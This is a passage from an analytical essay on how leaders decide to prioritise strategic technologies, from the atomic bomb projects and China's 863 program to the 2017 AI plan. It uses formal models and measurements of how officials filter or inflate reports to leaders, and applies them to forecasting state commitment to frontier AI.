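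The MAUD report also reached Moscow in October 1941. According to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), John Cairncross, a British spy for the Soviet Union, passed the report to the Soviet embassy in London. The embassy sent it to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, but nothing happened. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was no help. Beria also thought the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies was too good to be true. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* adds that he suspected a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive scientific dead end.

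The same document reached both governments in the same year, but only the United States acted on it at once. Information filtering explains some of the difference. Roosevelt heard about the report from an adviser who understood it, whereas Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, did not see it until about a year after it arrived. He then judged that very good physicists had written it, and he thought a bomb much more feasible than he had before. But the United States was also not yet at war, and it received the report from a friendly government with no reason to deceive it.

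The two slow American years count against treating delay as a symptom of dictatorship. Nobody around Roosevelt was afraid to bring him bad news, but the experts were unsure. Soviet experts were unsure too. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, urged the Soviet defense minister to develop atomic energy for military use (Maslov, 1941, *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*). He had also sent the ministry a proposal for a uranium bomb, and the ministry asked the Radium Institute for an opinion. The institute's director replied that the proposal had no realistic basis and contained "many fantasies", although he estimated that a bomb would need only 0.5 to 5 kilograms of pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal suited to a bomb (Radium Institute, 1941). He added that the country planned to produce just half a ton of uranium salts that year. His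 answer was defensible, since the first Soviet bomb was more than eight years away, and it shows that a reporting chain can stop an important idea even when nobody in it is frightened or dishonest.

### Two Soviet decrees

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist training as an air force engineer, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics and correctly inferred a secret project. After failing to persuade colleagues and officials, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. According to the New York Review of Books, it isn't clear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Holloway mentions that Stalin also received separate information about German work. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, credits Beria, who by that account first drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942. At least three reports from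 1942 could therefore have been the one that mattered.

Stalin at first backed only a small effort to study whether a uranium bomb was possible. On September 28, 1942 he signed the Soviet State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352* (1942), which told the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report on the question by the following April. An internal review, the Council of the People's Commissars' *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), found in February that equipment due on January 1 existed only as a draft. In 1944 the laboratory had 100 people, including support staff, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. That figure makes it hard to accept their claim that wartime leaders had "clearly identified a long-term strategic priority". Kurchatov, who ran the work, didn't think it was being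 treated as a priority either, and in September 1944 he told Beria that the situation "remains completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944).

The war explains much of this, but not what happened in May 1945. Germany had surrendered and Soviet spies were supplying detailed designs from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, when Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people. Stalin also probably knew before the Potsdam conference in July that the Americans were about to test a bomb, which Soviet agents had predicted would yield 5 kilotons.

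The United States destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. On August 20 Stalin signed a second decree, and almost every clause was different in kind from those in the 1942 decree. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria with its own staff, bank account and line in the state budget. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories to take over. No outside organization could interfere in the project or demand information about it without special permission. The 1942 decree would fail both tests proposed earlier for frontier AI, but this one would pass them.

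Stalin then committed money and people to the bomb project. Kurchatov (1946), in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov and Stalin*, recorded Stalin telling him not to look for cheap ways and to work "on a Russian scale". The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, but Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 people working on the project in 1951, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had first promised but much sooner than many Americans expected.

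Stalin therefore committed himself 46 months after the MAUD report reached Moscow and two weeks after Hiroshima. In those two weeks he had learned that the bomb worked, that it was more destructive than his agents had predicted, and that the United States was willing to use it, but nothing about how to build one. Holloway thinks the political shock mattered as well, since Soviet memoirs describe Stalin worrying at Potsdam that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. *Stalin and Intelligence*, summarizing Holloway, describes a ruler who was wary of what his spies told him, both about the German invasion in 1941 and about the bomb. Even an excellent secret report is weak evidence to someone who suspects that any such report may be a plant, but the destruction of Hiroshima could not have been faked.

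### Four scientists write to Deng

China's 863 program is the opposite extreme. On March 3, 1986, four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote directly to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, proposing that the country invest in strategically important technologies. Deng approved the idea within two days, according to *863 Program*, and the program was named after the year and month. According to China Daily, the background was President Reagan's "Star Wars" program, a plan to defend the United States against missiles partly from space.

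Two days is very fast for a government decision, and the small size of the request probably had a lot to do with it. The program probably received about 10 billion yuan over 15 years, which is about 0.7 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of the 1986 budget. *863 Program* gives the 10 billion as funding for 1986 alone, but that would have been 5 percent of all government spending, which is hard to believe, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* describes a program that ran through three five-year plans. The money also went to many fields, and the results included computer processors, supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft. Deng could approve the request without taking anything important away from anyone, much as Khrushchev could with Zelenograd. The scientists' reputations and Deng's existing enthusiasm for science must have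 helped, but nobody knows whether he would have answered in two days if the letter had asked for 5 percent of the budget.

The American program that worried the four scientists was also still mostly research. Reagan had announced plans for a shield and begun funding it, but no working shield existed. Stalin had needed to see a rival succeed, but a rival's commitment was enough for Deng's advisers.

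### Did AlphaGo cause the 2017 AI plan?

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game with enormous prestige in East Asia. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. China's State Council issued its national AI plan on July 20, 2017 (translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In a book extract published by Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee compares the first match to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch set off the American space effort. He writes that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the match and that China caught AI fever "overnight".

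The dates rule out the simplest version of this story, in which Ke Jie's defeat prompted the plan. The plan came out eight weeks after his first loss, which is very little time to draft a national strategy covering everything from speech recognition to military security. AI had also appeared for the first time in the premier's annual work report that March, before the match (Fortune, 2017).

Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough that it could have influenced Chinese AI policy. Quartz cites a *New York Times* interview in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI said that the Go defeats played a role. That falls well short of saying the defeats triggered the government's support for AI, and advisers would probably mention such a famous event even if it hadn't changed anyone's mind. The State Council had also included AI in its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before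 AlphaGo had beaten any professional.

American policy is the main rival to AlphaGo as an explanation for China's AI plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute, found evidence that China used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point for its own. The two explanations are compatible. Several weeks before the plan came out, Kania (2017) described in *AlphaGo and Beyond* the Chinese military's interest in AlphaGo and in "intelligentized" warfare, and an officer who had watched the match would have read American strategy papers more closely. Most likely, China would have produced a plan anyway, but AlphaGo strengthened officials who already wanted an AI policy and brought the plan forward, perhaps by a year or so.

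The plan was also probably not a commitment like the one Stalin made in 1945, since its "megaproject" reportedly spent so little. AlphaGo may have prompted a lot of enthusiasm without leading to much prioritization.

### Rulers who couldn't see their own programs

Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya both wanted nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed their programs from archives and interviews, reports in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) that neither man made the bomb his main priority, even after foreign air strikes had strengthened his interest in it. Wars with neighbors and threats to their own rule came first. Their commitment rose and fell for decades, so knowing that they wanted the bomb would not have been enough to predict what they would do.

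Saddam and Gaddafi also had a poor idea of what they were getting from their nuclear programs, because neither knew any nuclear science and their scientists told them only part of the truth. Braut-Hegghammer describes what happened in Iraq in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ran that agency, and Saddam gave him the nuclear program. In the fall of 1990 Kamil falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb.

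Libya's nuclear program did worse. Its scientists worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, throughout the 1980s without results. Some staff stayed away because of the commute, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes.

A ruler who is copying a rival's technology can check his scientists' work against the rival's, which a ruler working alone can't do. Saddam realized that he wasn't hearing everything, but he had no institution capable of checking. Beria had the same suspicion, and he could compare his physicists' work with stolen American designs. After the 1949 Soviet test, he sought out a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

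Foreign governments judged Iraq's nuclear weapons program no better than Saddam did, but they underestimated it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars trying to build a bomb. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, quotes a finding that American intelligence had been "totally unaware" of more than half the major installations. Shortly before the discovery, the head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency had called Iraq's compliance "exemplary".

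Hymans attributes such failures to the way rulers treat scientists. Where personal power overrides institutions, leaders meddle and scientists lose their professional motivation. By his count, all seven countries that started bomb projects before 1970 succeeded, taking seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took an average of 17 years. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, admired the book but found cases that fit its argument poorly. Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union, a personalized regime by Hymans's standards, ran the second most efficient bomb project in history. Gaurav Kampani noted that Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still achieved little. He put more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry.

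Kampani's explanation fits the Soviet and Chinese successes better. Stalin had a strong community of physicists before he started a bomb program. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2013) summary of Hymans's account, Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb and let a capable manager, Nie Rongzhen, run the program. Today's China resembles those two cases far more than it resembles Libya, so the possibility of failed execution is a poor reason to expect a Chinese frontier AI program to fail.

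### The patterns and the missing cases

| Decision | Who told the leader | Time to commitment | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb | Einstein, then Bush | 24 months to approval, 38 to the $315 million request | A British technical report |
| Soviet bomb | Spies through Beria, perhaps Flerov | 46 months from the MAUD report | Hiroshima |
| 863 program | Four scientists, by letter | Two days | The American "Star Wars" program |
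| 2017 AI plan | Advisers, mostly unnamed | Unclear, 16 months after Lee Sedol's defeat | AlphaGo and American AI policy |

Three of the four decisions followed a visible move by a rival. In the American case, Roosevelt's government feared a German bomb but had seen no sign that one was close. Messages that bypassed the bureaucracy were also common. Foreign breakthroughs and well-connected scientists may therefore be worth watching for when making a forecast.

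Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule, however. Even if they were a random sample, three out of four would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 percent for the true frequency. They are neither randomly chosen nor independent. The MAUD report played a part in both bomb decisions, the American bomb prompted the Soviet decision, and the same party made both Chinese decisions.

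A worse problem is that these cases are famous because they succeeded, as the 863 letter is remembered because Deng said yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders received 1,500 direct letters, and that 15 of them led to one of 20 great state programs. Letters then preceded 75 percent of the programs, but only 1 percent of letters led to one. A forecaster who has just heard about a letter needs the 1 percent figure, which historians can't find by studying only the programs.

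Nobody knows how often scientists' direct appeals to leaders succeed, but some cases hint that the rate is low. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote about a hundred letters to Stalin, who apparently read them and replied to two. In one letter, Kapitsa complained that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. Kapitsa left the bomb committee and Beria stayed. Maslov's appeal to the defense minister had no effect, and Einstein's letter led to a committee and a small order for graphite. Direct access also gives frauds a chance to persuade leaders. Kampani mentions an émigré physicist who convinced Argentina's president, Juan Perón, in the early 1950s that he had achieved controlled nuclear fusion.

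It is also unclear how often leaders learn of a rival's success and don't follow it. Soviet leaders knew about the ARPANET and still turned down most of OGAS. Hymans's list of bomb projects is better evidence than a collection of famous stories because it includes failures. But it covers only countries that started a project, so it provides plenty of evidence about execution and almost none about leaders who heard the case for a bomb and declined. Germany's refusal is one of the few that historians know well. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg what resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious.

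The timing of the Soviet decision is the finding most worth applying to AI, though it rests on one case. For nearly three years Stalin had a small but real program from which an outsider could have learned little about his intentions, and then he changed his priorities in two weeks. A forecaster who expected gradual growth would have missed the change. Frontier AI may not offer a moment as clear as the American success, which Stalin could date, because new models arrive every few months and each is somewhat better than the last. A leader waiting for comparable proof about AI might watch the frontier advance for years without seeing one event that settles the matter.

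## Why accurate reports may not reach the leader: the theory

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to try to explain why subordinates keep bad news from a ruler, as Saddam's nuclear scientists did. In these models, a few imaginary players have clear goals, and the modeler works out what each would do if the others also acted sensibly. The models help in judging the chance that an accurate report reaches the leader, which is the first link in the chain. Most concern a ruler trying to find out who might overthrow him, so applying them to AI takes some care.

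### The dictator's dilemma

People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, so he can't tell whether their praise is sincere. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests sent him all their lyre prizes, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

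The dictator's dilemma is the claim that repression leaves a ruler less well informed, because people hide what they think. Wintrobe further concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu seems to be an example. In late 1989, four days before his death, he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting a cheering crowd like the one he had drawn in 1968, and the video shows his shock when people jeered.

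Repression almost certainly hides discontent, but a ruler with a large police force may not need to know who is discontented, because the police can stop a revolt anyway. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, built a model to weigh these two effects. In the model, a ruler and an opposition don't know whether the public supports the ruler, but both see the same public signal, such as whether a crowd cheers. The crowd always cheers a popular ruler, and it also cheers an unpopular one if people are frightened enough. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize his security forces, which is easier in a more repressive state, and the opposition decides whether to rise up. He falls only if he is unpopular, he has not mobilized and the opposition rises up.

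Suppose the ruler and the opposition both start with even odds that he is popular, and the opposition will rise up if it puts the chance that he is unpopular above 30 percent. A popular ruler is always cheered. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might be cheered 20 percent of the time. Cheering then raises both sides' estimate that he is popular to 83 percent, so the opposition stays at home and he can safely do nothing. In a harsh regime, an unpopular ruler might be cheered 80 percent of the time, so cheering raises the estimate to only 56 percent and the opposition will rise up unless he mobilizes. He must choose between a mobilization he may not need and a 44 percent chance of losing power.

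The dilemma therefore arises only above a certain level of repression, and a ruler who can easily deploy his police can escape it. In the full model, Gehlbach and colleagues find that a ruler gambles as Ceauşescu did only at moderate levels of repression, and only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. He can also improve his odds by holding a partly rigged election that he might lose, because winning it is more convincing evidence of his popularity than a cheering crowd. In the harsh regime above, the best such election would raise his chance of surviving without mobilizing from 56 to 79 percent.

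This is a good answer to Wintrobe's conclusion about security, but it doesn't answer his point about information. It also assumes the ruler knows exactly how little the cheers mean, which Nero apparently didn't.

### Why rulers appoint people who know less

In "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued that dictators often surround themselves with mediocre people because competent subordinates are more dangerous. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) gives a simple version of the argument. A dictator relies on a lieutenant to judge whether a threat to his rule is serious. Every serious threat looks serious, but so do some harmless ones. A competent lieutenant is better at recognizing the harmless ones, so the dictator can avoid fighting them. But the enemy may offer the lieutenant a bribe to change sides, and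 if the enemy then wins, the dictator can't punish the lieutenant.

Suppose half of all threats are serious, and the punishment for a failed betrayal is as bad as losing $100,000. A lieutenant who spots 90 percent of harmless threats will be 91 percent sure of any threat that still looks serious to him, and he will change sides for any reward over $10,000. A lieutenant who spots only half of the harmless threats will be 67 percent sure, and will want more than $50,000. The second lieutenant is more loyal only because he is worse at telling when betrayal is safe, but a dictator with a lot to lose may sensibly prefer him.

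Egorov and Sonin survey mixed evidence from China. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution, Mao's purges from 1966 to 1976, removed the most competent members of the elite. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the party later avoided this problem by rotating and promoting officials, but Shih, Adolph and Liu found plenty of nepotism in the highest ranks. Mattingly concluded from 12,000 military appointments that regimes increasingly favor loyal officers over experienced ones when their worries shift from foreign to domestic threats. If that holds beyond the military, a leader who sees AI mainly as a contest with the United States should care more about the competence of the people in charge of AI.

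In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin calls the model a "toy model", like those physics teachers use to show the parts of an atom, and says such models are often impractical for precise forecasts. It also fits the official who decides which reports the leader sees much better than it fits the head of an AI laboratory, because the official might help with a coup and the laboratory head can't easily stage one. Zakharov's model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) is closer to the case of AI, because the subordinate has a second job, such as running economic policy, besides keeping the dictator in power.

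A ruler can also get loyalty from one person and competence from another, as Stalin did with Beria and Kurchatov on the bomb project. This gave him competent work, but every report from the physicists still went through Beria, whose main qualification was Stalin's trust.

### Yes-men without fear

Officials may echo their superiors even when nobody threatens them. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, looks at an ordinary firm that wants an employee to work hard at finding something out. The supervisor can't observe the effort or check the answer, so he compares it with his own impression. If that impression is any good, a careful employee will agree with it more often than a careless one. But an employee who can guess the supervisor's opinion can pass the test by repeating it. The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty, and it may do best not to reward performance at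 all.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both. That may be true of firms, but a dictator has more trouble making such a contract because nobody can hold him to it. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, argue that rulers with fewer limits on their power find it harder to make believable promises, and officials have particular reason to doubt a promise to reward bad news.

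Another remedy is to hide from officials whose evaluation of them will count. Becker Friedman Institute's *Subjective Performance Evaluation Influence Activities and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2022) describes an experiment with 3,785 civil servants in 788 Chinese townships, each of whom had two supervisors. Some learned at the start of the year's evaluation which supervisor's opinion would count, and the rest only at the end. Officials who don't know which supervisor to please have less reason to flatter either one. But this can't work at the top, where everyone knows the leader's opinion is the one that counts.

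Of these models, Prendergast's probably applies best to AI, since it requires neither a coup nor a secret police. It also complicates the chain of four links, because if analysts repeat what the leader already thinks, his technical prior affects both which reports he receives and whether he believes them. For example, accurate reports about AI might reach an open-minded leader 80 percent of the time and a dismissive one only 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who used 80 percent for the dismissive leader would lower only the probability that he believes the reports, when his skepticism should also lower the probability that they reach him.

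### Repression and bad advice

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2023) extends the vizier model over many years. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to repress the loser, in the harshest case by killing him. Repression may give the winner a period without a challenger, but it also gives him a reputation that will make anyone who later overthrows him afraid to leave him alive. He then has more to lose from being overthrown, so he chooses more loyal but less able lieutenants and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy.

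In the model, a country can avoid decline if rivals expect to survive defeat, because rulers then have less to fear and can risk having good advisers. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century, 17 held office more than once, which would have been very unlikely if losing had usually been fatal. But if everyone expects losers to die, a ruler gains nothing by sparing a rival, and the killing continues. Some countries may also move in and out of this pattern as particular leaders die.

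In the paper's 2026 version, Egorov and Sonin add that incompetent advisers may also cause bad decisions when the ruler's survival is not at stake. This claim would connect the theory to technology. It is plausible, but they assert it more than they derive it, because every policy choice in their model is about surviving a challenge. Stalin is an awkward case, because he had killed most of his old rivals by 1940 and then ran one of the fastest atomic bomb programs in history. Francisco Franco brought competent economic reformers into Spain's government two decades into his rule, though Egorov and Sonin point out that repression had fallen sharply by then.

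### A warning passes through five offices

None of these models has more than one or two people between the facts and the ruler. A real warning about AI might start with an analyst in a research institute and pass through a department, a ministry, a commission and the leader's private office. Suppose it has to get through five such layers, and each passes on an unwelcome warning with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that it arrives is

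0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a warning must pass through five offices, and each independently reports it honestly 80 percent of the time, it fails to reach the leader about 67 percent of the time. If all five offices always made the same choice, the warning would arrive 80 percent of the time.

Now suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance that ignoring frontier AI would be dangerous, and he hears no warning. Assume for simplicity that nobody sends false alarms. In 200 situations with those odds, the danger would be real in 100, and no warning would arrive in 67 of those. He would also hear no warning in the 100 situations without danger. The danger is therefore real in 67 of the 167 silent cases, or 40 percent. That is not far below his initial 50 percent, so the silence should hardly reassure him.

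A leader who overestimates how reliably his officials pass on warnings will make a much larger error. If he thought each office passed on 99 percent of them, the same silence would lead him to lower his estimate of the danger to about 5 percent. More of that error comes from his not knowing about the filtering than from the filtering itself.

### Letters and rival agencies

Suppose the analyst also writes directly to the leader, as the four scientists wrote to Deng in 1986, and the letter has an independent 50 percent chance of reaching him. This doubles the chance that he gets at least one warning, from 33 to 66 percent. He also learns more from hearing no warning, which should now lower his estimate to 25 percent.

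Letters also come from cranks and from frauds like Perón's fusion physicist. Suppose an alarming letter would arrive half the time when the danger is real and a quarter of the time when it isn't. A leader who thought the danger was 50 percent likely to be real should then raise that estimate only to 67 percent after receiving one.

Competing agencies also help. With two separate chains of five offices each, a warning reaches the leader 55 percent of the time, and with three, 70 percent. Agencies also readily report one another's failures, which a single agency would hide. But the chains usually meet before they reach the leader. If they all pass through a private office that forwards 80 percent of unwelcome news, the chance of a warning getting through cannot exceed 80 percent, however many agencies there are. And if every agency avoids a subject because the leader is known to dislike it,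 a second chain adds almost nothing.

Rulers have political reasons to keep such channels few. Egorov and Sonin note that a ruler who depends on secret services for information in effect shares power with them, while a free press informs the public as well as the ruler. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found in 2009 that dictators with less oil allow freer media, apparently because they have more need to know whether their officials are doing their jobs. A Gulf monarch may therefore understand his own AI program poorly, but this matters less for news about American models, which he can get from the foreign press without freeing his own.

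### Suppression and inflation in reports about technology

The dictator's dilemma is probably weaker for a rival's progress in AI than for unrest at home. Discontent is dangerous to report because it reflects badly on the ruler, while a report that an American company has built a better model reflects badly mainly on whoever was supposed to keep up. Other officials may be glad to send such a report, as Lebedev and Keldysh were in 1952 when they wanted help with their own computers. Evidence about AI is also easier to check than evidence about public opinion, since a leader's staff can try a foreign model themselves.

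It may be just as strong for failures at home. A Chinese official who reports that a state laboratory has wasted its chips is in the same position as Kitov was when he criticized the Defense Ministry.

Filters can exaggerate welcome news as well as suppress unwelcome news, such as a rival's lead. If five offices in turn each overstate a laboratory's progress by 10 percent, the leader will hear a figure 61 percent too high. He could correct for this if the exaggeration were always the same, but it won't be. A false report of success, like the one Saddam got in 1990, can be worse than silence because it seems to answer questions the leader might otherwise have asked.

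Officials can inflate their reports without much dishonesty. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than his superior about several projects and wants nearly the same things, but gives no weight to what the superior could gain by rejecting them all. He therefore recommends the project that looks better, even when he and the superior would both gain more from another. An official who thinks a large training run would be worth more might still propose humanoid robots, because a leader can watch them walk across a stage. Bénabou's *Groupthink* shows how people can also come to believe their own good news. Wishful thinking spreads through a group when each person's denial harms the others, because the denial makes the situation worse and therefore more painful to face.

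The two kinds of filter can have opposite effects on spending. A leader who never learns of a rival's lead will probably spend too little on frontier AI, and one who hears that his own companies have caught up may also see no need for a special effort. But a leader whose officials oversell AI because it is fashionable could spend heavily on it because of a false report. He would then have recognized AI's importance without an accurate report, and an outsider who assumed that bad information always leads to neglect would have failed to predict it.

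Nobody designed these models to predict AI policy, so the predictions below are extensions of them.

| Model | Prediction about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wintrobe | Leaders of harsher regimes know less about failures in their own AI programs | Archives showing that leaders of harsh and mild regimes were equally well informed |
| Gehlbach and colleagues | A leader who distrusts reassuring reports funds frontier AI as insurance if he can do so cheaply, and otherwise gambles that the reports are true | A leader who distrusts the reports, could easily afford a program and doesn't start one |
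| Egorov and Sonin, on viziers | A leader who begins to fear a coup replaces the experts who brief him on AI with loyalists who know less | A threatened leader who gives independent experts more authority over AI |
| Prendergast | Official assessments of AI follow the leader's known opinion and change soon after it does | Agencies that keep contradicting him and whose heads keep winning promotion |
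| Egorov and Sonin, on degenerate autocracy | Decisions about AI get worse the longer a repressive leader rules | Repressive leaders whose technical decisions improve late in their rule |

All five predictions describe tendencies, so one contrary case would weaken a model without refuting it. The prediction adapted from Gehlbach and colleagues is the most surprising, because it implies that a badly informed leader might prioritize frontier AI sooner than a well-informed one. It also extends its source model the furthest, since a frontier program costs far more than putting police already on the payroll into the streets. Prendergast's prediction is the easiest to check while a leader is still in power. An outsider can date the leader's public statements about AI and see whether official assessments changed before or after them. If they usually change afterwards, outsiders could learn something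 about Xi's opinion from a new wave of enthusiastic Chinese reports about AGI, but very little about the technology.

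## How much autocracies misreport: the measurements

The formal models explain why officials might distort their reports, but not how large the distortion is. To measure it, researchers compare official figures with something harder to fake, such as electricity use or the light cities give off at night. Their studies cover economic growth, harvests, corruption and policy trials rather than AI, so forecasters can learn more about AI from the conditions in which distortion appears than from the exact size of the distortion.

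A government can also lie to the public while knowing the truth itself. Misreporting weakens the first link in the chain, the arrival of an accurate report, only when officials give their superiors false information or leave information out.

### Growth figures and night lights

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images to check reported gross domestic product (GDP). Places get brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments can't alter the images. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, a government reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent.

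Exaggeration on that scale compounds. If an economy grew by 5 percent a year and its government reported 6.75 percent, the official figures after 21 years would show an economy 41 percent larger than the real one.

The method assumes that, if no government lied, the same amount of growth would add as much light in an autocracy as in a democracy. That could be wrong if autocracies grow more through projects such as mines and dams, which add a lot of output but little light. In an earlier draft, Martinez (2017) reports that economic structure, electrification, urbanization and the quality of statistical offices don't explain the gap. He also finds that the gap is wider in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. Governments have more to gain from reporting high growth at those times, and there is no obvious reason why growth would produce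 less light then.

The 35 percent is an average across many regimes, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. It also concerns published figures, and a dictator who orders his statisticians to inflate a figure knows it is false. Martinez's finding about which figures are falsified is more useful here. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), he explains that autocracies leave their trade figures alone because outsiders can check them. They exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify.

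### Provincial figures and electricity

Chinese provincial leaders report growth to the superiors who decide their promotions. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) tests whether they exaggerate more when the stakes are highest, which it takes to be when a province changes its party secretary or governor. For 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, Wallace subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. Few people watch the electricity figures, so officials have less reason to alter them. The gap was about one percentage point wider in years with a leadership change, and 1.2 to 1.6 points wider in quarterly data.

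This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly zero to two points for the annual figure. Provincial leaders might also have produced some real growth that uses little electricity, although the result barely changed when Wallace allowed for services and construction. His method can't detect lying by a constant amount, so a province that added two points every year would look honest.

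Officials sometimes falsify electricity figures too. In 2012, as the economy slowed and unsold coal piled up, power executives said that local officials had forced plant managers to hide the full extent of the slowdown from Beijing (Taipei Times, 2012). Investors and some Chinese officials were treating electricity as the best measure of the economy, which gave local officials a reason to falsify it. If officials inflated both GDP and electricity figures in the years Wallace studied, they exaggerated GDP by more than he found.

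Reported growth that clusters just above official targets can be another sign of misreporting. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which very few provinces reported growth below their target and many reported growth just above it. Some of the growth that lifted provinces over their targets could be real, since officials who are slightly short in November can still approve more spending, such as on a new road.

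Beijing was at least partly aware of the misreporting. Li Keqiang, who ran Liaoning province in 2007 and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he looked at electricity, rail freight and bank loans. Wallace also notes that the provinces' GDP figures add up to more than the national figure, so the national statisticians presumably discount them. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace 2017) argues that informal channels can substitute for formal ones in China's economic reporting. If so, a general secretary with a trusted protégé in a province may not need its statistics.

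### The grain reports of the Great Leap Forward

Discounting a false report helps only if the leader knows roughly how false it is. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly expand industry and farming, and local officials competed to announce miraculous harvests. That September, one rice yield in Guangdong was claimed to be about 450 tons per hectare, some 60 times today's Chinese average. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists the exaggeration in 22 provinces that year, which ranged from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

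The leadership knew the reports were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that he had allowed for exaggeration and expected a harvest of 425 million tons. He guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons, so even the guaranteed figure was 88 percent too high.

In the famine that followed, 16 to 30 million people died. To find out who knew about it, Fan and colleagues compared Beijing's decisions about how much grain each province had to send away with provincial leaders' decisions about how much state grain to sell back to hungry villages. Beijing mostly didn't see the resale figures. By 1959 the provinces were selling back more grain where the famine was worse. But Beijing did not start sparing the worst-hit provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it exported 4.16 million tons of grain, more than in any other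 year of the 1950s and 1960s. Provincial leaders therefore seem to have known about the famine about two years before Beijing acted on it.

Mao's decisions are imperfect evidence of what he knew, because he may have known more than he was willing to act on. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely, since peasants were the party's base and ignoring their deaths would have been politically suicidal. But they also mention that a few reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959. Beijing told the local officials to find a solution, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control. Also in 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the false yields, though not about famine, and Mao purged him. Some of the failure therefore occurred at the second link, belief.

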